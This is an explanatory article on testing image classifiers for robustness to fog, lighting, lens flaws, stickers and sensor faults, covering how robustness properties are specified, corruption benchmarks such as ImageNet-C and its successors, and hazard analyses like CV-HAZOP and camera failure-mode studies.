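# Testing image classifiers against weather, lighting, camera position, stickers and sensor faults

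## What it means for a classifier to be robust to its surroundings

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "stop sign" or "bicycle", to a digital picture. Developers usually judge one by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Robustness testing measures how accurate the classifier remains when its surroundings change the picture, for example through fog, fading daylight, an odd camera angle, dirt on the lens or a sticker on the object. Engineers need such tests because classifiers that score well on public test sets often do worse in use. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between a limited set of test pictures and an open world.

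### How a classifier works and why it can fail

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The classifier, nowadays almost always a neural network, runs those numbers through a long series of arithmetic steps to produce a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is its answer. Developers collect labelled examples instead of writing rules for telling a stop sign from a speed limit sign. A training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the scores agree with the labels.

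How a trained classifier behaves depends heavily on what its training examples show. If nearly all of them show stop signs in clear daylight, training has done little to prepare the network for fog, and the scores it gives a foggy picture may be close to arbitrary. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) gives examples in which ResNet50, a widely used classifier, failed to recognise cars in photographs after changes in contrast, blurring or added noise, although people can easily see the cars.

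Testers cannot try every possible image. Zendel and colleagues calculate that a grayscale image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^739,811 forms. Testers therefore have to choose which images to use, and it is sensible to start from how an image is produced.

### From the light source to the label

Zendel and colleagues based a checklist of hazards on the path that information takes from the light source, through the air to the object, and through the air again to the camera and the software. Each step can lose or distort information the classifier needs. From here on, a condition means anything outside the classifier that changes the image without changing the right answer. Every family of conditions enters somewhere along this path.

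Lighting can change how an object looks in an image. Dusk reduces the light that reaches the object, a low sun produces glare, and a second lamp or a hard shadow can make one half of a sign look different from the other.

Weather changes the air between the object and the camera. Fog droplets remove part of the object's light and scatter light from elsewhere into the lens. *Computational Image Formation* (2023) gives the usual simulation as a sum of those two effects, attenuation and "airlight". The object gets dimmer and the grey airlight gets brighter, so contrast drops, and it drops further with distance.

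An object's surface absorbs some wavelengths of light and scatters others, which is why a blue object looks blue. Dirt, snow and stickers change the light that the surface scatters. Leaves, a parked van or mud on the camera's window can block that light altogether, which is called occlusion. A sticker designed and placed to cause a wrong label makes the object a physical adversarial example.

Camera position determines which of the scattered rays reach the camera. Distance affects how many pixels the object fills, and angle affects how squashed its shape looks. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a bare sensor would record a blur, because every pixel would collect rays from many parts of the scene. A camera therefore admits light only through a small opening. A poorly focused lens, scratches, frost on the glass and the curve of a windscreen all change which rays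 reach each pixel.

The sensor adds errors as it turns light into numbers. Light arrives in discrete packets, so a dim scene gives a grainy image (shot noise), and very bright light saturates the sensor. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) sorts the faults of car cameras by cause, such as misalignment at the factory, ageing electronics or an unstable power supply. It also notes whether each fault changes the brightness of pixels, their position, or both. The effect on pixels is more useful to a tester than the cause, because a fault can affect a classifier of single images only through the pixels it changes. Software can then degrade the image further, since JPEG compression discards detail to save space and enlarging a small image leaves visible blocks.

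Real conditions can affect several steps between the scene and the classifier. Night reduces the light, which increases noise, and rain both hangs in the air and sits on the lens. Tests often simplify this by applying a corruption, a computed change to an existing image that imitates a condition. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) compiles 15 corruptions, including motion blur to imitate a fast-moving camera and impulse noise to imitate errors in transmitted bits. Each has five levels of severity. A corruption usually reproduces the effect at only one step, so imitating a wet night accurately requires combining several.

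### The five parts of a robustness property

Robustness is commonly defined as a system's ability to maintain its performance under any circumstances. The draft standard 24029-3, which the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment in December 2025, repeats this definition. Nobody can test a system under every circumstance, but the draft also requires a description of each disturbance and its intensity, with a threshold for the result.

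In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) ask what is robust and what it is robust to. They build on a scheme by Freiesleben and Grote, who treat robustness as a relation between a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance. For an image classifier, it helps to separate the condition from its range, which gives five parts. The table lists them for a classifier that must recognise stop signs from a moving car.

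| Part | What it fixes | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | What changes | Fog |
| Range | How far it changes | Visibility from 100 to 1,000 metres |
| Images | Which pictures the claim covers | Daylight photographs of unobstructed stop signs, 26 to 60 metres away, on the roads where the car will drive |
| Performance measure | What the tester counts | Share of images in which "stop sign" scores highest, with a score of at least 0.75 |
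| Pass mark | What is good enough | At least 98% at every visibility tested |

Here is the robustness property in full: *in daylight photographs of unobstructed stop signs 26 to 60 metres away on the car's intended roads, the classifier ranks "stop sign" highest, with a score of at least 0.75, in at least 98% of images at every tested fog visibility between 100 and 1,000 metres.* The minimum distance and the score threshold are based on *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a simulation study that uses a stopping distance of 25.55 metres and a threshold of 0.75. A car with that stopping distance could not stop in time if the classifier recognised the sign only at 20 metres. The other numbers are illustrative, and a real project would have to justify them.

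A classifier that called every picture a stop sign would satisfy even this careful statement. A second requirement, covering the same range of fog, must therefore limit how often the classifier labels other signs as stop signs. Tamponi and colleagues describe the general trade-off between missed detections and false alarms, and say that which matters more depends on the system's purpose.

The pass mark deserves the most suspicion. An absolute mark, like the 98% above, is based on what the job requires. A relative mark is based on the classifier's own accuracy on clean images. Hu and colleagues use a relative mark, requiring that accuracy within a stated range of change not fall below accuracy on the original images. An inaccurate classifier can pass this test, as their own small illustration shows. ResNet50 labelled one of three original images correctly and two of six versions with altered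 brightness, so it passed because its accuracy was one third on both sets.

Hu and colleagues also define a requirement on consistency, which is how often the label stays the same after the image is changed. It can be measured without knowing the correct label. ResNet50 failed this requirement on the same nine images on which it had passed the other one. Its label stayed the same in all three of the mildest changes but in only five of the six overall.

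Because a test uses a limited number of images, a classifier can also pass by chance unless the pass mark allows for sampling error. When Hu and colleagues tested ResNet50 with added noise, they estimated an accuracy loss of 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. Their rule adds 1.645 standard deviations to the estimate, which brings the plausible loss to about 1.5 points. They recorded a failure because the test could not rule out a real drop in accuracy.

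It is largely unsettled who decides how robust a classifier must be. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires an appropriate level of robustness from high-risk systems but, as Tamponi and colleagues point out, contains no metric or threshold. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) leaves the decision to a team of safety, AI and domain experts. In its case study of a driverless train, the team sets a separate threshold for each listed condition, based on how likely and how serious that condition is. Using separate thresholds seems to me to be sound engineering practice, because a single threshold for drizzle and blinding sun would be hard to justify.

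### Average case and worst case

A range contains many conditions, and there are two basic ways to turn performance across them into one number. Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for an image, *y* for its right label and *c(x)* for the image under condition *c*. The average-case figure is the expected accuracy over a distribution *C* of conditions:

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big]$$

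The worst-case figure is the lowest accuracy over a set *S* of conditions:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_{c \in S} P(f(c(x)) = y)$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich use the first form for corruptions and contrast it with the second. The second is common in work on adversarial examples, where *S* contains small changes tailored to the classifier.

Suppose a classifier is right on 97% of images in clear air, 96% in mist, 94% in light fog, 88% in moderate fog and 60% in dense fog. If those conditions make up 60, 20, 10, 7 and 3% of the hours of use, its average accuracy weighted by hours is just under 95%. With equal weights, the average is 87%. The worst-case accuracy is 60% whatever the weights. If the pass mark is 90%, the classifier passes on the average weighted by hours but fails on the equally weighted average and the worst case.

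The average weights each condition by how often it occurs, so it suits an estimate of how many errors a year of service will bring, but a rare condition that causes many errors barely changes it. The minimum does not depend on how often conditions occur, but it does depend on which ones the tester includes in *S*. Leaving out dense fog raises it from 60 to 88%. The minimum is also harder to measure, because a search that tries only some members of *S* can miss the most damaging one, and the lowest accuracy it finds may then be higher than the true minimum.

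Gaps between test points can also affect the average. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) criticises benchmarks that use only five preset values per setting, and reports a robustness gap that appeared once the test covered the continuous range. Performance does not always decline smoothly, either. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* tested a group of models on one simulated approach to a stop sign, with extreme weather and a tree in the way. It found that their average scores were erratic, and that the models disagreed widely until the car was very close.

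### When the picture no longer holds the answer

These tests assume that the correct label stays the same when the surroundings change. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) includes this assumption in its definition of common corruptions, which change an image's appearance but not its content. The assumption can fail when the corruption is severe. If visibility drops to 40 metres, neither a driver nor an ordinary camera can see a sign 60 metres away, so a wrong label reveals little about the classifier. Testers should exclude such images from any property about correct labels, or test whether the system declines to answer.

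Hu and colleagues ran an experiment with about 2,000 participants to find how much an image can change before people get worse at recognizing what it shows. Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers sorted the altered pictures by a computed measure of visible damage, from 0 for no loss to 1, and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. The range below that point is the human-tolerated range, in which visual change does not affect human recognition. For frost, it reached 0.84 on ImageNet photographs and 0.61 on the much smaller pictures in CIFAR-10, so a limit from one kind of image does not transfer to another.

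If people can classify an altered image correctly, that is good evidence that the image still contains the information needed to classify it. Their failure after seeing it for a fifth of a second is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a longer look or a better algorithm might recover it. A classifier should therefore handle at least the range of changes that people tolerate.

### Where the list of conditions should come from

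A robustness property can be precise in all five parts and still concern the wrong condition. Researchers hold four views on how to choose which conditions to test.

Hendrycks and Dietterich favour testing every classifier on the same list of common corruptions, so that results are comparable and developers cannot pick the tests that suit them. Zendel and colleagues, Schnitzer and colleagues, and Tamponi and colleagues want the list to depend on where and for what purpose the classifier will be used. For a vehicle, this means basing the list on its operational design domain, the written statement of the roads, weather, hours and speeds in which it has to work. Researchers who study adversarial examples prefer to search for the most damaging condition within set limits, because a list drawn up in advance can miss it. Those who build test sets from photographs taken in real fog, snow and darkness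 argue for using real conditions, because simulated ones may leave out whatever makes the real ones difficult.

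## One standard list of image corruptions for every classifier

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose one fixed set of conditions for testing every classifier. They applied their 15 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and released the result as ImageNet-C.

A shared list of corruptions takes little work to use because it can be applied to photographs that already have labels, so nobody has to wait for fog or label new pictures. Applying 15 corruptions at five severities to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images gives 3.75 million test images. Anyone can download the same files, run a classifier on them and compare the results with published ones.

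The more ambitious argument is that a standard list can test general ability. No list can contain every condition, but people cope with distortions they have never met. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carnival parade, where someone who has never seen a shower of confetti still recognises objects through it. If a classifier copes with 15 corruptions it wasn't trained on, there is some reason to hope it will cope with a sixteenth.

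### The fifteen corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich sorted the corruptions into four groups.

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Dim light, the arrival of light in packets, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted window, a fast-moving camera, a camera rushing towards the object |
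| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice on a lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting and object colour, stretched or squeezed patches, enlargement of a small image, file compression |

Most of the corruptions take only a few steps of arithmetic. Gaussian noise adds a random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to each number in the image, and a wider curve gives a higher severity. Impulse noise replaces scattered values with extreme ones. Defocus blur replaces each pixel with the average of a small disk around it, and frosted glass blur swaps pixels at random. Hendrycks and Dietterich made fog with the diamond-square algorithm, a computer graphics method that builds a random cloud texture by filling in a grid at finer and finer steps. Each image gets its own cloud texture because real fog varies even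 at the same density.

The five severities run from barely visible to nearly destructive. The published images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) warn in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that computing the corruptions afresh in memory can change the results, especially for fine-grained noise. To compare results, two laboratories therefore need to use the same image files as well as the same list of corruptions.

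### Why developers should not train on the list

If a classifier had trained on the 15 corruptions, a high score on them would be little evidence of how well it handles others, because a network can master one distortion without improving on a similar one. Geirhos and colleagues showed this by training versions of the ResNet-50 network on distorted pictures in 16 everyday categories. A network trained on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount within fixed limits, beat human observers on pictures with that noise. Another network was trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. It did no better than guessing on uniform noise (6.25% with 16 categories), although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

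Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore ask developers not to train networks on ImageNet-C's corruptions. They rely on developers' honesty, and ask anyone who does train on these corruptions to say so. Developers may still train with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and use ordinary practices such as cropping and mirroring. For tuning, they can use four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation.

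### From error rates to one score

Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates on the two are not comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. Write $E_{s,c}^{f}$ for the share of images that classifier *f* gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error is

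$$CE_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is its average over the 15 corruptions:

$$mCE^{f} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} CE_c^{f}$$

A classifier can get a low mCE simply by being accurate on everything. The relative corruption error isolates the damage that the corruption does, by subtracting the error on clean images at every severity:

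$$\text{Relative } CE_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The error rates in this example are invented.

| Invented error rates (%) | Clean | Fog 1 | Fog 2 | Fog 3 | Fog 4 | Fog 5 | Sum for fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 86 | 94 | 390 |
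| New classifier | 24 | 42 | 52 | 62 | 70 | 79 | 305 |

The corruption error for fog is 305/390, or 78%. The relative version subtracts five times the clean error from each sum, which leaves 185 for the new classifier and 170 for AlexNet, a ratio of 109%. The new classifier makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet, but fog increases its error by more. If its corruption error for JPEG compression were 64%, the mean over the two corruptions would be 71%.

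Real results show the same pattern. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE from 100% to 76.7%, but the relative mCE rose to 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the progress and that robustness itself had barely changed. However, the relative measure somewhat favors less accurate classifiers. AlexNet already gets 43.5% of clean images wrong, so corruption can add fewer errors.

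Classifiers can also rank differently on corrupted images than on clean ones. DenseNet-121, another network, had an error rate of 25.6% on clean images, slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but its mCE (73.4%) and relative mCE (92.8%) were lower. A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would have chosen ResNet-50, even for a job with many poor images.

Each corruption counts for one fifteenth of the mCE, so the four kinds of blur make up 27% of the score and fog less than 7%, whatever the weather where the classifier will work. The mCE therefore doesn't predict the error rate in service. It also doesn't measure whether the label stays stable when the image changes slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion set, ImageNet-P, to test this with sequences of more than 30 slightly different frames. When the picture gradually changed in scale, the network ResNet-18 changed its top answer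 between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

### Adding depth and real lenses

ImageNet-C treats a photograph as a flat sheet, so its motion blur is the same for a nearby post and a distant hill. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, bring in the distance of each point from the camera. Their fog is the usual sum of attenuation and airlight, written as a formula:

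$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,\big(1 - t(x)\big), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here *R(x)* is the clean pixel, *A* is the light that the fog scatters into the camera, *d(x)* is the distance and *β* is the thickness of the fog. *t(x)* is the share of the object's light that gets through. If *β* is 0.03 per metre, for example, 74% of the light from a sign 10 metres away reaches the camera, but only 17% of the light from a sign 60 metres away does. With the same distances, the researchers can also blur only the near or far part of a scene, and make close objects streak more than distant ones when the camera moves.

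The full set has 20 corruptions. Some, such as new light sources and changed viewpoints, need a three-dimensional model of the scene, which ordinary photographs lack. For ImageNet-3DCC, the version for classifiers, Kar and colleagues used a neural network called MiDaS to estimate distances from each photograph. They checked this method on scenes with known distances. A network's errors on pictures corrupted using estimated distances had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors on pictures corrupted using the true distances.

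They also compared their focus blur with the output of Adobe After Effects, a professional visual effects tool. A network's errors on the two sets of pictures had a correlation of 0.80, well above the figure for ImageNet-C's defocus blur. This is only indirect evidence of realism for classifiers, because the network estimated the orientation of surfaces instead of classifying objects, and After Effects is itself a simulation. Classifiers followed broadly the same trends on ImageNet-3DCC as on ImageNet-C, but depth mattered more in close comparisons. One training method, ANT, beat another, AugMix, on ImageNet-C but only matched it on ImageNet-3DCC.

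Defocus blur in ImageNet-C spreads each point of light into an even disk, but a real lens produces lopsided shapes that vary with colour. Makers of car cameras may accept such flaws to save money, and heat can worsen them during use. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2023) introduces OpticsBench, a test built from four kinds of flaw: astigmatism, coma, trefoil, and a mixture of defocus and spherical aberration.

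The method starts with the light wave as it leaves the lens. A perfect lens would give the wave a spherical shape that converges on one point. The method describes the departure from that shape as a weighted sum of standard patterns, the Zernike polynomials, with the weights measured in wavelengths of light. A Fourier transform converts the distorted wave into the smear that a single point of light would leave on the sensor. The method then applies that smear to every point of the picture, separately for red, green and blue.

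Müller and colleagues matched the size of each blur to the defocus blur in ImageNet-C, so that differences in accuracy would come from the blur's shape. The ranking of the 70 networks they tested changed with the kind of blur, and they judged the even disk that ImageNet-C uses for defocus to be a poor model of real lenses. At the highest severity of astigmatism, ResNet-50 lost almost 65 percentage points of accuracy. That figure overstates the loss to expect on whole photographs, because real lenses blur less. However, a pedestrian who fills only a few dozen pixels of a larger picture could be blurred that much.

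Real lenses also combine several flaws. *Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras* (2026) describes LensCorruptions, a benchmark that accounts for this by testing classification and object detection with the prescriptions (design data) of 100 real lenses.

### Whether robustness carries over to other corruptions

Gains on the listed corruptions show general ability only if they carry over to corruptions outside the list. Developers mostly seek such gains through data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. Mintun and colleagues found that a developer can obey the ban on training with the listed corruptions and still train on images that closely resemble them. They trained classifiers with various alterations, none of which was motion blur, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric changes helped, but colour changes did not.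 The geometric changes helped because the procedure overlaid shifted copies of a picture, and the result looks like a blur.

To measure kinship, they passed images through a network before and after an alteration and recorded the average change in its last internal layer. Call this change *f*. The distance between a set of augmentations *a* and a corruption *c* is then

$$d = \min_{a}\,\big\|\,f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\,\big\|$$

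which is the gap between the typical corruption and the augmentation nearest to it. Across 512 combinations of augmentations, a smaller distance went with fewer errors. The rank correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, although the measure worked poorly for brightness.

The researchers then wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C. This list, ImageNet-C-bar, includes checkerboards, sparkles and concentric waves. They set its severities so that both lists would be about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives average error rates, not mCE.

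| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lost nearly all its advantage on the new list, while AugMix, which mixes many kinds of alteration, kept more than half. Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new list was not simply harder. These results weaken the claim that a good ImageNet-C score proves general robustness, although gains on ImageNet-C do extend to similar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues also found that only a small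 share of the altered training images has to resemble a corruption for the classifier to benefit.

Training on lens flaws also gave mixed results. Müller and colleagues trained a ResNeXt50 network on their simulated aberrations, using 100 of ImageNet's categories. Its accuracy rose by 21.7 percentage points on those aberrations and by 6.8 points on the common corruptions, which it had not seen in training. It gained nothing on JPEG compression or contrast. In their own test, it improved least on the even disk of defocus blur, the only shape left out of training.

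A newer method shows the same pattern. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a network to favour internal pathways whose output changes little under corruption. With an ordinary ResNet-50, this lowered the mCE by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C, 1.9 on ImageNet-3DCC and 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar. Combined with AugMix, it cut the mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8 to 68.1% but raised it on ImageNet-C-bar from 74.8 to 75.4%, an increase that testing on ImageNet-C alone would have missed.

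The same results give some support to a shared list, because broad improvements in training can evidently help well beyond one list. A modern training recipe, which includes stronger augmentation and better optimisation, lowered a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 66.5%. The improvement was larger on ImageNet-C-bar, from 79.4% to 66.1%, and about the same on ImageNet-3DCC as on ImageNet-C. ConvNeXt-base, a newer network, reached 53.6% on ImageNet-C, so its corruption errors still averaged more than half of AlexNet's.

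The best published scores look much higher on test sets that apply the same family of corruptions to smaller pictures. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers partly on computer-generated images repainted in the style of artworks. They left the tests' noise types out of the noise they added during training, and report accuracies of 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.86% on TinyImageNet-C. Scores vary so much with the task that an accuracy above 90% on ten categories is a poor guide to how well a classifier can tell hundreds apart.

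### When the classifier has met the condition before

Withholding the corruptions can also make a test too severe. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the objection that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications because it gives the classifier no prior knowledge of a corruption, even one that the classifier encounters repeatedly. A fixed camera with a scratched lens has the same scratch in every picture, so its owner could reasonably let the classifier adapt to it.

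Some classifiers now keep adjusting to new, unlabelled images while in use. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for doing this. The network often has to treat its own guesses as correct answers, so early mistakes can build up, and repeated adjustment can erase what it learned in its original training. One accuracy figure per corruption is not enough for such a classifier, because its result on fog may depend on whether it has just processed an hour of snow. The tester therefore also has to fix the order and length of the image stream. A test without adaptation is still useful for measuring performance on the first foggy image, before the network has had a chance to adjust.

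### Groups and severity levels

The four groups in ImageNet-C are convenient, but they mix causes. The noise group covers both dim light and errors in transmitted bits. Brightness and contrast both depend on lighting, yet brightness is classed as weather and contrast as digital. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, May 2026) proposes labelling every corruption by both its cause and its visible effect, such as noise, blur or occlusion. The cause can be the environment, the sensor and optics, the image processing, or a fault in transfer or another part of the system. Together, the two labels produce twelve groups.

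The double label helps with blur, for example, because a badly focused lens, a moving camera and smoothing by the camera's software can produce similar pictures. Focus blur depends on distance, motion blur depends on exposure time, and smoothing is often the same across the whole picture. A classifier that handles one kind of blur may fail on another, and the remedies differ.

Regrouping the corruptions makes gaps in the list easier to see, but it does not change a classifier's mCE, which averages over individual corruptions. Becker and colleagues added 16 camera and system failures to a test of object detectors, programs that locate objects as well as label them, and found abrupt failures that the usual corruptions do not represent well. They have not yet tried the scheme on classifiers.

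Severity is a harder problem. Becker and colleagues measured how much each level alters a picture, using two standard formulas for image similarity (PSNR and SSIM) and one based on a neural network (LPIPS). The damage increased unevenly between levels and sometimes fell. For frost, level 4 did less damage than level 3 according to PSNR and SSIM. For elastic transformation, level 2 did more damage than level 5 on all three measures. Different corruptions at the same level also did different amounts of damage, and their order depended on the measure. At level 3, fog was far more damaging than defocus blur according to PSNR and SSIM, but defocus blur was more damaging according to LPIPS.

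Supporters of ImageNet-C can fairly reply that the order and spacing of the five levels do not affect the comparison between two classifiers, because the corruption error adds up the errors at all five. They can also reply that dividing by AlexNet's errors makes up for some corruptions being stronger than others. Becker and colleagues themselves regard their measurements as descriptions of the image, not as predictions of how hard it will be to classify.

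That reply covers rankings, but a robustness property also needs a range of conditions. The newer tests come closer to providing one because they measure lens flaws in wavelengths and fog thickness per metre. But both sets of researchers matched their severity levels to those of ImageNet-C to keep the results comparable, which lost much of that advantage. Level 3 fog in ImageNet-C doesn't correspond to any particular visibility in metres, so no score on it can show that a car will recognise stop signs when visibility is between 100 and 1,000 metres.

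## Tests derived from the place where the system will work

The main alternative to a standard list is to start from the place where the classifier will work, and to derive the conditions, their ranges and the pass marks from it. The argument for doing so is that a test matters only if the condition will occur in use and a wrong label would then do harm. Write *p(c)* for the share of images taken under condition *c*, *e(c)* for the classifier's error rate under it and *h(c)* for the average harm of an error. The expected harm per image is then

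$$H = \sum_{c} p(c)\,e(c)\,h(c)$$

A condition that never occurs where the system works causes no errors there, however badly the classifier handles it. Suppose a delivery robot photographs a million signs a year, 5% of them in mist. Cutting its classifier's error rate in mist from 2% to 1% would prevent 500 errors a year. If the robot's camera never produces elastic distortion, cutting the error rate on that distortion from 40% to 20% would prevent no errors. It would still raise the classifier's score on ImageNet-C by more than the improvement in mist would.

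The harm term also keeps rare conditions on the list. A low sun may affect only a small share of driving hours, but a missed stop sign can kill someone. Sun glare is among the conditions covered by the US federal investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software. Outsiders can check claims about conditions where the system will work, because weather records show how often visibility on a given road drops below 100 metres.

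### Listing the conditions

In a hazard analysis, experts search systematically for the ways a system can fail and the conditions that cause each failure. Zendel and colleagues derived their checklist from a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method that originated in the chemical industry. Engineers there combine a quantity, such as the flow through a pipe, with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". They then work out what each combination would mean and what damage it could do.

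Zendel and colleagues divided the path from light source to label into seven locations: the light sources, the medium (usually air), a single object, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They described these locations with 52 parameters, five of which (transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles) describe the medium. Seven of the 17 guide words are used in every HAZOP, and the rest, such as "close/remote" and "faster/slower", cover space and time.

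Combining 52 parameters with 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. At least three of the researchers worked through each location, compared their results and discussed the differences. This took a year and produced 947 entries. There are more entries than combinations because one combination can have several meanings, though some had none.

The published *CV-HAZOP Checklist* shows how an entry for something like fog comes about.

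| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Location | Medium |
| Parameter | Particles |
| Guide word | More |
| Meaning | The medium holds more particles than expected |
| Consequence | The particles scatter light and reduce transparency |
| Risk | Object recognition gets worse, perhaps severely |

The same combination produced other entries, including one that an algorithm may mistake the particles for texture. Combining "remote" with transparency produced an entry about distant objects, which become too faint to detect because the medium lets less light through as distance grows. A tester who reads both entries knows to vary the distance to the sign as well as the fog.

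Zendel and colleagues tried out the list on stereo vision, which works out distances from the shift between two pictures taken side by side. Six experts went through the 947 entries and judged 552 irrelevant to the task and 106 impossible to decide from the test pictures alone. They then looked for the remaining 289 hazards in three public test sets.

| Test set | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
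|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

The task description included snow, fog and rain, yet all three sets lacked many effects caused by the medium, the sensor and multiple light sources. Identifying a missing hazard is useful because its entry describes a picture that someone still has to take.

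The experts also outlined the areas of each picture where they had found a hazard, and the researchers ran six stereo algorithms on the pictures. They counted a distance as wrong if the measured shift was off by more than two pixels. Across all 18 pairings of algorithm and test set, error rates inside the outlines were 1.05 to 2.23 times those for whole pictures. Boxes of the same size at random positions had about the same error rates as whole pictures, so the small size of the outlined areas does not explain the result.

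This is decent evidence that the entries describe real difficulties, at least for stereo vision. It is weaker than it looks because the people who drew the outlines knew what makes stereo algorithms fail. The KITTI results are also erratic, since that set lacks true distances for more than half of its pixels. This kind of test also can't reveal hazards that are missing from the list.

### Going through the camera part by part

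HAZOP suits systems that are poorly understood at the start. Engineers who know the hardware can instead use failure mode and effects analysis, in which they list the ways each part could fail, work out the causes and effects of each failure, rank the failures by probability and severity, and deal with the worst. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) applies this method to the front camera of a car.

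One study divided the camera into its lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor, and described 26 failures. Some failures alter the picture, as when ice on the lens blocks part of the view. Others can prevent the camera from producing one, as when ice breaks its body. Only failures that still produce a picture belong in a test of the classifier, because other parts of the vehicle can easily detect a missing picture.

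Ceccarelli and Secci had to leave out the ranking because they found no reference data for credible risk ratings. Instead, they measured how the failures affected six object detectors, using software that simulated 130 versions of the failures on street photographs. They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines the share of cars found with the share of detections that are right. The table shows the results for a detector built on ResNet50, which scored 88% on clean pictures. The average for colour fringes is calculated from the four published scores.

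| Imitated failure | Versions | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the lens | 36 | 78 | 88 | 86 |
| Scratched or broken lens | 16 | 60 | 87 | 82 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 5 | 21 | 87 | 67 |
| Uncorrected colour fringes | 4 | 7 | 56 | 29 |

Broken pixels did little damage, and the same detector still scored 84% with 500 black pixels scattered over the picture. Ice and condensation hurt all six detectors badly when they covered much of the view. Colour fringes, which the camera's processor normally removes, did more harm than dirt or scratches. Few people would have guessed this, so measuring the damage was worthwhile even without data on how often each fault occurs.

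Testers need to specify how much of the lens the raindrops cover, not just that there is rain on it. Scores ranged from 21 to 87% depending on which picture of drops the researchers laid over the photograph. These scores are for detectors, which had to place a box that overlapped the car by at least 70%. A classifier that only names the object may be less affected.

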